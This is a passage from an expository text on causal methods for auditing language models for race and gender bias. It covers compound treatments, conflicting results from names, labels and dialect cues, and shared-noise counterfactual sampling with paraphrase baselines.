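Setting total cholesterol to medium means choosing a combination of HDL and LDL, and no combination is a more minimal change than another. Dong distinguishes two cases. In one, a variable has a definite effect, and studies disagree only because the available interventions have side effects. In the other, the variable lumps together things with different effects, so even an ideal intervention on it is ambiguous. Pearl partly allows for the second case when he agrees that body mass index is a coarse proxy and that researchers should ideally describe obesity by many factors. His defence then applies to the whole list of factors, not to body mass index itself. Dong's main complaint is that Pearl seems to treat race like obesity, although people disagree about what race consists of, including whether it is socially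 constructed.

Pearl also concedes that his rules give a range of effects for instructions such as "paint the wall red or blue" or "exercise at least half an hour each day", because these do not set a variable to one value. In an audit of the loan model, if an applicant with a = 1 had a record of "5 or 7", the score would be 55 or 75, so the model could either reject or approve the applicant. Getting a single answer requires more assumptions. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, uses a rule for shifting probability from some possible worlds to others. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, take a weighted average over the different ways of making "A or B" true.

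### One effect for each edit

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models. Replacing "male" with "female" is an unambiguous change to the text, but it also changes the statistics of the words and the relations between them, so it is unclear how else it affects the model's processing of the prompt. They call every such edit a compound treatment because it combines the attribute with the words that express it. An auditor can't convey an applicant's sex in a prompt without using particular words, just as nobody can lose weight without using a particular method.

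Let E be the collection of edits that make an input x signal a′ instead of a, and let e(x) be the input after edit e. The effect of the attribute on the output for x is then a set with one value for each edit:

{ f(e(x)) − f(x) : e in E }

For the loan model, E contains one edit and the set is {5}. For a résumé, suppose that changing the label from "male" to "female" changes the probability of an interview by −0.02, changing the pronouns by 0, and changing the first name by +0.05. The set is {−0.02, 0, +0.05}. An average over it depends on how much weight each edit gets:

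| Weight on label | Weight on pronouns | Weight on name | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +0.010 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.050 |

The average is negative whenever the label has more than two and a half times the weight of the name. Suppose one employer's form asks for the applicant's sex and hides the name, while another employer accepts résumés that give a name but don't state the sex. Auditors of the same model could report −0.02 for the first employer and +0.05 for the second, and both figures would be right.

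Similarly, in the credit-scoring test by Cyberey and colleagues, changing the gender field and changing the names moved Fin-Llama3-8B's predictions in opposite directions.

Combining the edits adds more values to the set. Changing the label, pronouns and name together need not have an effect of −0.02 + 0 + 0.05 = +0.03, because the pronouns may add little information once the name has indicated the applicant's sex. Making only one of the changes can leave a contradictory résumé, with "female" next to "he". Rewriting the biography might also change the applicant's sports, schools and career breaks, so the auditor has to decide which of these to change, as in the path-specific version of counterfactual fairness.

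### Treatment variation irrelevance

The choice of edit would not matter if all versions had the same effect. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, express this condition, called treatment variation irrelevance, as

Yⱼ(a, k) = Yⱼ(a, k′)

for every individual j, every value a and any two versions k and k′ of that value. Here Yⱼ(a, k) is the outcome for j when version k brings about the value a. In an audit, j is a file, k is an edit and Y is the model's output.

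The condition is strict because it applies to every individual. Suppose the label adds 0.03 to the output for one résumé and subtracts 0.03 for another, while the name does the opposite. Both edits have an average effect of zero, so they look interchangeable if only averages are compared, even though each applicant's output differs by 0.06 depending on which edit is used.

When versions of an intervention have different effects, one remedy is to specify the intervention more closely. An auditor could replace "James" with "Emma" in the first line and change every pronoun, but the result would be the effect of that particular edit, and another name might give a different result. *Causal Inference* makes the same point about obesity. Someone who specifies exactly how and when people's weight will change is describing the effect of that programme rather than the effect of obesity.

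The treatment is easier to define in hiring than in medicine. The textbook considers an employer who looks at a résumé and a photograph before deciding whether to interview an obese applicant. The treatment is then obesity as the employer perceives it, and the biological causes of the applicant's weight may be irrelevant. Similarly, an auditor only has to specify how an application conveys that the applicant is a woman, not how she might have come to be one.

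Another remedy is to try many edits and check that the effect is stable across them. The three invented edits would fail this check, as would the edits to the gender field and names for Fin-Llama3-8B. A stable effect is useful evidence, but only about edits like those the auditor tried. For example, if swapping among 50 first names gives consistent results, the auditor still has little evidence about the effect of changing pronouns.

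The auditor can also report an average over the different ways of changing the attribute and state the weights. VanderWeele and Hernán give the example of a patient who has to decide on an operation but can't choose the surgeon. For that patient, the average over surgeons is the relevant figure. In a randomized trial, the usual comparison between groups estimates such an average even if nobody recorded who operated on whom. But a claim that surgery is better on average always refers to how the hospital assigned surgeons at the time.

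Researchers can reasonably choose the versions in more than one way. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a study of how rates of heart disease would change if everybody exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. Under one plan, people who currently do less would do exactly 30 minutes. Under another, each of them would get a duration drawn at random from those of similar people who already do at least 30. Likewise, an auditor could always make the smallest edit that signals that the applicant is a woman, or draw the cues at random from real applications by women with similar qualifications. The second method gives a better idea of what happens to actual applicants, but it needs data on how they present themselves.

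*Estimating the causal effects of income on health* suggests that arguably no exposure in epidemiology satisfies the strict condition, and that it may matter more for researchers to state which kinds of change their estimate combines. Similarly, Yang and colleagues measure the average effect of the particular edits they used, compared with the effect of harmless paraphrases, and do not present it as the effect of gender itself.

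### Choosing an actual string

Pearl's do(x) needs a variable to act on. In the loan model, that variable is the field a. In a language model, the obvious variable is the whole prompt. Setting the prompt to a particular text is a definite intervention, but on the text rather than on sex. To use do(sex = female), the auditor needs a causal model with a separate variable, between the words and the output, for the sex that the language model infers. A minimal intervention would change that variable and leave the words unchanged.

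Activation steering comes closest to this. But when Cyberey and colleagues steered Saul-7B with race vectors from two different sets of texts, one vector raised the conviction rate about four times as much as the other. This could happen if the network represented race as a mixture, like total cholesterol, but poor estimates of a single direction could also explain it.

An auditor without access to the network's internals can only change the text sent to it. "Make the applicant a woman" then means "change the label, or the pronouns, or the name", and Pearl says an either/or instruction like this has a range of effects. In practice, he and Hernán would require similar things of the auditor. Hernán's approach requires the auditor to state the edit. In the discussion below his 2015 post, Pearl says that if an action has side effects the causal model leaves out, its effect is undefined until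 someone adds them. An auditor who changes a name would therefore have to add to the model whatever else the name conveys, such as age or social class.

Pearl's reply helps more once the results are in, because it lets the auditor ask how much of an edit's effect comes from the attribute. Suppose the label and the name both make the applicant's sex completely clear, and the label conveys nothing else. The label's effect of −0.02 is then the effect of the inferred sex, so the name's effect of +0.05 must include +0.07 from something other than sex. But this calculation assumes that the label conveys only the applicant's sex, and a box marked "female" might also signal that sex is relevant to the decision.

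## Why names, labels and dialect give different verdicts

The label and the name in that example had made-up effects, but real cues also give conflicting results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict with 14.8 million prompts. The study started with 501 questions a user might ask a chatbot about whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to ask for, or whether a certain treatment is illegal. It expanded these to 14,440 by varying the wording, jobs and cities. It used only questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or sex, so it counted any gap between groups as bias.

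The study used four kinds of cue. The name cue was a line before the question saying that the user was called, for example, Tyrone. The names came from three published lists, with 50 for each combination of race and sex. The explicit label was a similar line saying that the user was, for example, a Black male. The conversation history was an earlier chat between a language model and a real American of the relevant group, taken from one of two datasets. The dialect cue, which signals only race, reworded the question from standard American English into African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". A language model did the translation, and a native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected two.

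The audited models were GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B.

### Agreement between cues

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer without a cue. They then checked whether different cues for the same race moved the same answers in the same direction. Two lists of names for the same race had an average correlation of about 0.99, and the two sets of conversation histories had a correlation of 0.92. Names and labels correlated at 0.84, and histories correlated with other cues at about 0.7. Dialect had the lowest correlation with the other cues, at 0.49.

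The figure of 0.99 is weak evidence that names reliably signal race, because Black names and White names also correlated at about 0.99 with each other. Most of a name's effect on the answers therefore had nothing to do with race, and may have come simply from adding a line with a name in it. Across all cues, the Black and White versions of the same cue correlated at 0.98, while different kinds of cue for the same race correlated at only 0.66, so the choice of cue affected the pattern of answers much more than the choice of race.

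A model can react to the mere presence of a name. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that Qwen 3.7 Max gave the same applicants lower scores when their Chilean surnames were included. The drop was 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Replacing a Black name with a White one cancels any such shared effect, because both versions contain a name. A dialect audit has no equivalent safeguard, because it usually compares African American Vernacular English with standard English, which is not marked as White in the way that a White-sounding name is. This difference in design may explain part of the disagreement between name and dialect audits.

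*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues in seven models and reported much higher correlations, between 0.91 and 0.96. The two studies are compatible because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated only the changes that the cues produced.

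### How often the verdict changes

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. They tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with 95 percent confidence intervals that did not overlap. Cues for sex conflicted in the same way, also in eight of nine combinations.

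Most of these reversals are small. Depending on the cue, Llama 3.1 recommended salaries from 0.6 percent lower to 1.5 percent higher for Black users than for White users. GPT-5.2's rate of favourable legal answers ranged from 4.1 percent lower to 2.4 percent higher for Black users. With so many prompts, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats Black and White users very differently.

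Tonneau and colleagues also estimated how often an auditor who used only one cue would reach the wrong verdict. The verdict could be that the model favours one group, favours the other, or treats them equally. For each combination, they used the majority verdict across all the cues as the reference. A single cue disagreed with the majority in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for sex.

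That conclusion is a little too strong. Two cues can disagree because one shows a gap and the other shows none, not only because they show gaps in opposite directions. The majority may also be wrong. Three of the seven or eight cues in each combination were lists of names, which nearly always agree with one another and so strongly influence the majority verdict. This helps to explain why names rarely disagreed with the majority, while dialect did so in six of the nine combinations for race. If the users of a real system write in dialect and don't give their names, the dialect verdict is the relevant one, even when it is in the minority.

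Weeber and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they counted statistically significant differences between groups. They tested 24 combinations of a task with age, sex or race. Only one combination showed a difference when they put a name in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message), but 20 did when the user's own message stated the attribute as a label. Real conversation histories produced differences in nine combinations, and in seven of those nine, no other cue revealed exactly the same differences.

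### What the models infer from each cue

A cue may fail to affect a model because the model does not connect it with the group. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by giving each model the same prompts and asking it to guess whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often it answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. The last column shows how each cue changed the prompt's reading level, in American school grades. Without a cue, the average prompt was at about a sixth-grade level.

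| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 | OLMo-2 | Change in reading level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% | +1.6 grades |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% | −0.7 |
| Names, three lists | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | 0% | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Conversation history, two datasets | 0.1–1.7% | 0.2% | 0% | +4.5 to +5.1 |

Labels almost always led Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 to infer the intended race, but the other cues seldom did. If a name leads a model to infer that the user is Black in only one prompt in ten, finding no gap between Black and White names is weak evidence about how the model treats users it identifies as Black.

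The models' guesses also predicted their advice better than the cues did. Across versions of the same question, with reading level controlled for, GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White. The race that the cue was meant to signal made a difference of only $238. But when Tonneau and colleagues also controlled for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, the guess had a statistically significant effect in only four of the nine combinations.

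Cues also differ in what else they add to a prompt. A conversation history made the average prompt several times longer, and much more cheerful and polite, because it included a helpful chatbot's earlier replies. Reading level alone significantly predicted the answers in all nine combinations, but not always in the same direction. Each extra grade of reading level lowered GPT-5.2's recommended salary by $254 and raised OLMo-2's by $400.

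OLMo-2 never predicted that a user who wrote in African American Vernacular English was Black, yet dialect affected its advice more than that of any other model. It recommended medical care about 8 percent more often to these users than to those who wrote in standard English, gave favourable legal answers about 4 percent more often, and suggested salaries about 8 percent lower. A model can therefore respond to a cue for a group without inferring that the user belongs to it. In a causal graph, this is a path from the user's words to the answer that does not pass through perceived race.

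This evidence is limited to what OLMo-2 answered when asked to guess a user's race. It guessed White for nearly everyone and missed a third of the users whose prompts stated that they were Black, so it might have detected the dialect's association with race without reporting it. It is also unclear which features of the dialect changed the salary recommendations. The translation lowered the reading level by 0.65 grades, which at $400 a grade would reduce the recommended salary by only $260, far less than the 8 percent drop. Most of the effect must come from something that reading level doesn't measure, such as particular words, grammar or informality.

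### What a name signals besides race

The names in the three lists can suggest more than race and gender. One list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Mamie and Minnie, while another includes Jamyra and Taniyah, which suggest a much younger person. A list of White men's names includes Shlomo, Stavros and Maksim, which suggest a religion or a country of origin.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers what they associated with the 30 names in their audit. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also gave Black names a lower social status in 56 percent of ratings, and never did so for White names. They found Black names less familiar than White or Hispanic ones. In 95 percent of ratings, they assumed that people with Hispanic names were born abroad, so Morla and colleagues decline to interpret any result for these names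 as an effect of race. The researchers recruited this small group themselves, but larger surveys support the finding about status.

Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected more than 150,000 ratings of 1,000 names from 11,530 people in five surveys. Americans expected people with Black names to have less education, less income and a lower social class than people with White names. Their expectations were lower still for people with Hispanic names. When the researchers stated the person's degree in one survey, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class, although the gap was much smaller for people with an Ivy League degree.

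It is difficult to solve the problem by choosing Black names that suggest a higher class, because people recognize those names as Black less often. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people which race they associated with names from New York birth records. About 92 percent of children named DaQuan have Black mothers, as do about 92 percent of those named Jabari, but 57 percent of the Jabaris' mothers had at least some college education, compared with 13 percent of the DaQuans'. Respondents identified names as Black 91.8 percent of the time for the quarter of Black names whose mothers had the least education, but only 59.5 percent of the time for the quarter whose mothers had the most. Adding a typically Black surname, such as Washington, raised the average rate for Black first names from 75.0 to 82.5 percent, and adding a typically White one, such as Becker,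 lowered it to 66.5 percent.

The names that signal race most clearly are thus also the ones that signal low status most strongly. This can change an audit's result even if employers ignore class completely. Suppose an employer takes 10 points off the score of anyone it believes to be Black and reacts to nothing else in a name. If the employer never mistook a White name for a Black one, an auditor would find a gap of about 9 points using the names that signal race most clearly, and about 6 using names that signal both race and low status more weakly.

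People sometimes misjudge the race a name is meant to signal, partly because of perceived class. In *What Race Is Lacey?* (Barlow and Lahey, 2018), student volunteers were four times as likely to call a White name Black if they thought the person's mother was uneducated rather than highly educated. An auditor who uses low-status White names to control for class may therefore also signal race.

*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a database that can help auditors choose names. It has ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names, and of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of them. These characteristics vary widely even among names of the same race and sex, so auditors can look for Black and White names that match on the most important ones. They can't match names on everything, however, and people's ratings may not apply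 to language models. When Tonneau and colleagues used the names most strongly associated with Black people in the database, GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black in only 8.6 percent of prompts.

Yet the four models that Morla and colleagues questioned identified the race of every name correctly. The studies used different models and names. Morla and colleagues also presented each name alone, whereas Tonneau and colleagues included it in a question about something else. A model may be able to identify the race a name suggests but be little influenced by it when answering a question about weight loss.

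### From association to decision

If names signal class, a gap between Black and White names might be a reaction to class. But a reader can associate a name with low status and still ignore that when deciding. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether the employers in their study were reacting to class and found little evidence that they were. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, reanalysed an experiment in which American legislators received messages from people with many different names. They used public records to estimate the social status and political resources that each name might convey, and neither predicted whether a legislator replied. However, public records of the people who have a name may not match what legislators believed about them, and Crabtree and colleagues point out that Americans are often mistaken about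 such things.

The study of Chilean surnames tested whether language models' associations with a surname carry over into their decisions. In Santiago, some surnames are concentrated among wealthy families in a few neighbourhoods. Abdullah X selected ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. He included the rare surnames because a model might react only to a name being unusual. He asked eight models to divide 100 points among possible universities or schools, ordered by status, for a person with a given surname. He then gave the same models applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the surname.

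Seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with higher status than common ones, but their decisions barely differed between the two. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points for high-status institutions but scored applications with those surnames 0.01 points lower. For five models, the results ruled out an effect of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

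With only eight models, the true correlation could be much higher or lower than 0.20. Stronger evidence comes from several models that had a strong association but a precisely measured effect close to zero. The main test told the models how to weigh the evidence, which left a surname little room to affect the decision, but removing those weights produced no clear effect either. So showing that a model associates a name with low status is not enough to explain a gap in its decisions, and auditors can't infer discrimination from the association alone.

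Class may matter more when the input states it directly. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found that changing names or stated race altered 2.2 percent of 11 models' decisions, while changing the prestige of an institution or expert altered 5.8 percent. Trivial edits such as punctuation altered about 5 percent, so neither average is strong evidence of an effect. In hiring, though, changing prestige altered 10.9 percent of decisions. An employer could defend some of those differences, since a degree from a more selective university may be relevant to the job.

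Differences in scores may also come from features of a name other than race, such as how easy it is to pronounce. In the hiring audit by Morla and colleagues, White men scored lowest where scores differed reliably by name. The researchers had assumed that White men's names would be the easiest to pronounce, which would have ruled out pronunciation as the cause. But their volunteers found Black names easier and rated White men's names the second hardest of the six groups. When the researchers removed the hardest surname, Schroeder, White men still scored lowest in three of the four cases. This is some evidence against pronunciation as the cause, but the researchers would not have known to check it without asking people about the names.

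### Dialect and explicit labels

Dialect tests come from the matched-guise method in sociolinguistics, in which researchers play recordings of the same content in two accents or dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024 and found that models made racially biased decisions about people based on dialect alone. Researchers call this covert bias because the text never mentions race.

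Newer studies still find dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave models tweets with the same meaning in standard English and African American Vernacular English and measured which stereotyped traits the models associated with each version. The bias was larger when a model received both versions together. Training the models to treat the two versions alike reduced the gap for some traits when they received one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to pairs.

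Dialect, like a name, can suggest several things about a person at once. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared judgments about housing across four varieties of English: standard American, African American Vernacular, Nigerian Standard and Nigerian Pidgin. The two Nigerian varieties differ in prestige, but both suggest a Black speaker. They concluded that racial identity and prestige are distinct sources of bias. An auditor who compares only standard American and African American Vernacular English changes both the suggested race and the prestige of the dialect.

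Some evidence supports the view that hidden cues reveal a model's true bias and that labels make it behave well. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's decisions when the prompt indicates a person's demographic group with an explicit label, a logic puzzle that the model has to solve, or a name typical of the group. Its score is the percentage of decisions in favour of a group minus the percentage against. For most models, the score was lower with puzzles and names than with labels. Training against discrimination could explain this, if it taught models to be careful mainly when the prompt mentions race or sex. The mock trial with Saul-7B, in which labels and steering had opposite effects, fits the same pattern.

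Other results point the opposite way. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse. Weeber and colleagues found by far the most differences between groups when the prompt explicitly stated the user's attributes. Older users, for example, got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only if the prompt stated their age. One possible reason is that people usually mention their race or age only when they want the answer to take it into account, so a model may treat the statement as a request for tailored advice. On two tasks, conversation histories often led to higher results for Black users than for White users, while explicit statements did the reverse.

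Labels therefore don't consistently understate or overstate bias. An explicit label can trigger caution, stereotypes or an attempt to personalise the answer, and the balance seems to depend on the model and the task. With a label, the auditor at least knows that the model has received the information. Labels are a good way to test how a model responds when a prompt states somebody's race, but the results are a poor guide to its behaviour when race is not stated.

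### Testing the whole bundle

An employer might object that real applications contain several cues at once. A woman's application may contain her name, her way of writing, the clubs she joined and the gaps in her career. If a model treats such applications worse than equally good ones from men, she loses the job whichever cue caused it. On this view, the auditor should test all the cues together, because separating them makes the audit less realistic.

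*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, cites research in which nine open-weight models could still detect applicants' demographic identity from the prose of résumés after the identifying details had been removed. This finding is a good objection to an audit that flips only a name, because the rest of the text may still signal the original identity.

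But a realistic bundle of cues has to match those that applicants actually have. Only 18.9 percent of the Black children in Gaddis's New York records had a name more common among Black families than White ones, so an audit with names like Lakisha and Jamal represents a minority of Black applicants. Many Black Americans do not speak African American Vernacular English, and some people who speak it are not Black. An application that combined a distinctive name, a dialect and a stereotyped list of hobbies would describe very few people.

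An invented example shows how far the bundle can differ from its parts. Suppose that a model takes 6 points off any application with features of African American Vernacular English and adds half a point for a distinctively Black name. Among equally qualified applicants, 20 percent of Black people and 2 percent of White people write with those features, and 19 percent of Black people and no White people have such a name. If the effects simply add up, the average gap is

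−6 × (0.20 − 0.02) + 0.5 × 0.19 ≈ −1

An audit of names would find half a point in favour of Black applicants, and an audit of dialect would find 6 points against them. An audit with representative applications would find about 1 point against them. All three results are correct, but only the last measures how the model treats equally qualified Black and White people in this pool. That result could change if the employer advertised the job elsewhere.

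The average for the whole bundle of cues does not show the employer what to fix. Here, removing names from the applications would slightly widen the gap, because names were the only cue that helped Black applicants. The auditor has to test the cues separately as well to discover this. Whether a penalty for dialect is itself a penalty for race depends on what race is.

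## Separating the attribute's effect from rewording, sampling noise and question format

An auditor who has settled on one cue and one exact edit can still mistake random variation for an effect of the edit. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. Suppose a model approves an application with probability 0.6 under the original name and 0.5 under a new one. The auditor runs the two versions in pairs many times and counts how often the decisions differ. If the runs are independent, the new name loses an approval in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of pairs and gains one in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent. The decisions therefore differ in 50 percent of pairs, but two runs of the unchanged application would differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent. That 48 percent is the noise floor, the rate at which the output changes when nothing relevant in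 the input has changed.

The auditor can also use the same random number for both runs. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and approves if it is below the approval probability, which is 0.6 for the original and 0.5 for the renamed version. The decisions then differ only if the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens in 10 percent of pairs. If the software instead approved the renamed version when the number was above 0.5, each version would keep its approval probability, but the decisions would differ in 90 percent of pairs.

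| How the two runs are paired | New name loses an approval | New name gains an approval | Decisions differ | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent numbers | 30% | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
| Same number, same rule | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| Same number, opposite rules | 50% | 40% | 90% | 10 points |

The net loss is an interventional quantity. The auditor can estimate it from two separate batches of runs, and it is 10 points however the runs are paired. The flip rate is a counterfactual quantity, because it depends on how each case's outcome under one name relates to its outcome under the other. The chance that an applicant approved under the original name would have been denied under the new one is also counterfactual. It is 50, 17 or 83 percent, in the order of the table. The two loan equations, 6 + u and 6 − u, differed in the same way.

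### Reusing the random noise

To pair the runs of a real language model, the auditor has to control how it picks words. At each step the network gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a program called the sampler draws one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write the sampler as a structural equation:

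next token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + u(t)

Here p(t) is the probability of token t, and u(t) is a random number drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. This rule picks each token with exactly the probability the network gave it. The numbers u(t) are the background factors, so keeping them fixed while changing the prompt produces a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the outcome depends on a single random number, the difference between their values of u. The flip rate in the example is then 10 percent.

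Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a sea captain called Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. With fresh sampling noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but Lyra loses everything she loves at the end of her story, while Maeve gets her lost sailor back. The change of name caused the different ending, since the noise was the same.

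They also used the method to look for bias. The model invented 114 people, listing each person's age, sex and other facts, with income near the end. They then changed each person's sex and had the model rewrite the rest with the same sampling noise. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the people who were originally men, and stayed the same or rose for most who were originally women. Comparing the original men and women would not have shown this, because their median incomes were the same. But the sample is small and came from three runs of one prompt.

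The simplest way to reuse noise is to start both runs with the same seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. This works when the model writes its whole answer afresh, but not when the second run starts partway through a text, as with Maeve, because the generator goes back to its beginning. Chatzi and colleagues therefore stored the generator's state at every token. Long answers are also a problem because the noise is tied to positions in the text. Once one answer is a word longer than the other, the same noise falls on different parts of the sentence.

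Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, developed a similar method for cases where nobody kept the noise. They infer which values of u could have produced the observed text, which is Pearl's abduction step. They point out that interventional distributions do not determine which counterfactuals are right, so someone has to specify how the sampler works. They chose Gumbel noise partly because it is simple and has been used in research on human choices. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), counterfactuals generated with Gumbel noise always raise the probability of the token that the model actually produced. In the example, an application approved under the old name has an 83 percent chance of approval under the new one, compared with 50 percent for a fresh run.

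Reading the code can sometimes settle this question, unlike the one about the lender's unknown equation. For example, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, works in the Gumbel way. But the flip rate then depends partly on the sampler, so two companies could serve the same model, with the same probability for every answer, and have different flip rates.

Pairing has a more practical benefit, which Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, worked out for comparisons between models. Sharing noise changes how outputs pair up but not how often each output occurs, so the average difference stays the same. If the two scores tend to rise and fall together, its variance is smaller:

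variance with independent noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance

The same formula applies to one model and two prompts. In the example, the variance of the difference is 0.49 with independent noise and 0.09 with shared noise. To estimate the 10-point gap with a standard error of 2 points, the auditor needs 1,225 pairs with independent noise but only 225 with shared noise. In their tests, Corvelo Benz and colleagues reached the same conclusions with up to 75 percent fewer samples. They also proved that sharing noise can change a ranking based on how often one model beats another, even with unlimited data, because such win rates, like flip rates, depend on the pairing.

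### Comparing a flip with a paraphrase

Shared noise does not control for a model's sensitivity to wording. Any edit, even one unrelated to race or sex, can change the model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each flip with a harmless paraphrase that changes about as many tokens in the same text.

GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases and had up to 50 attempts to match the size of each edit. For one patient who described pain in her arms after sneezing, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense". Size matters because larger edits change more answers. On one medical question, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 6 percent of patients when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the tokens, and for 14 percent when it altered 60 percent.

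The first test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after the researchers had removed those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. Swapping gender changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9 percent of cases. The paraphrases changed 14.1 percent, a difference of about seven questions, so the 14.9 percent alone is not good evidence of serious gender bias in diagnosis. A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answers less often, but the gender swap changed more of them than the paraphrase did, 7.4 percent compared with 6.0 percent, with a p-value of 0.038.

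Gender may still have affected the smaller model's answers. By a rough calculation, the p-value of 0.27 means the swap could have changed up to about 3 percent more answers than the paraphrase did. The test does rule out gender accounting for nearly all of the 14.9 percent.

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had concluded that changes in gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence clinicians. It has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient can manage at home. The researchers tested two Llama models with four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases and adding colourful ones. They applied five statistical measures to each combination of model, question and edit, which made 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only 5 showed a larger change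 than the paraphrase, all for colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender.

In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did. These included the gender swap in the larger model on two of the three questions. In 12 of the 14, the edit's effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase. Some of that drop may come from differences between the statistical tests. Still, an effect can be more than chance and no bigger than the effect of harmless rewording.

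Some of these tests had little chance of detecting an effect. When asked whether a patient needed resources such as laboratory tests, the smaller model answered yes for 99 of the 100 original descriptions, so an edit could hardly increase the number of yeses. Yang and colleagues' simulations showed that flip rates often miss moderate effects that comparing the model's probabilities can detect.

### Size and direction

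The paraphrase test did detect gender bias in another dataset. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Men and women were equally common in both professions, so gender did not help predict the answer. Across 4,472 biographies, changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the reverse change raised them by about as much. A drop of 0.5 would reduce a 50 percent probability of "professor" to 38 percent.

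However, few biographies had probabilities near 50 percent, so the shift seldom changed the answer. In the larger model, the swap changed only 0.7 percent more answers than the paraphrase did. An audit that counted changed answers would have found a negligible effect. The shift was easy to detect because it went in a consistent direction, and there is no reason to expect paraphrases to favour professors over nurses.

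The difference between size and direction matters when reading results from DiscrimEval, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 70 scenarios in which a model recommends yes or no on an important decision about a person. The prompt states the person's age, race and gender. The original study found that Claude 2.0 was more favourable to women and to people who were not White, and less favourable to older people. Yang and colleagues ran the scenarios on two Llama models and found a similar pattern. For the larger model, describing the person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 73 percent.

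They then compared 14 changes of gender, race or age with matching paraphrases. None had a significantly larger effect than its paraphrase, and they describe the demographic signal as statistically indistinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing. They note that this result does not contradict the finding about Claude 2.0, since they tested other models.

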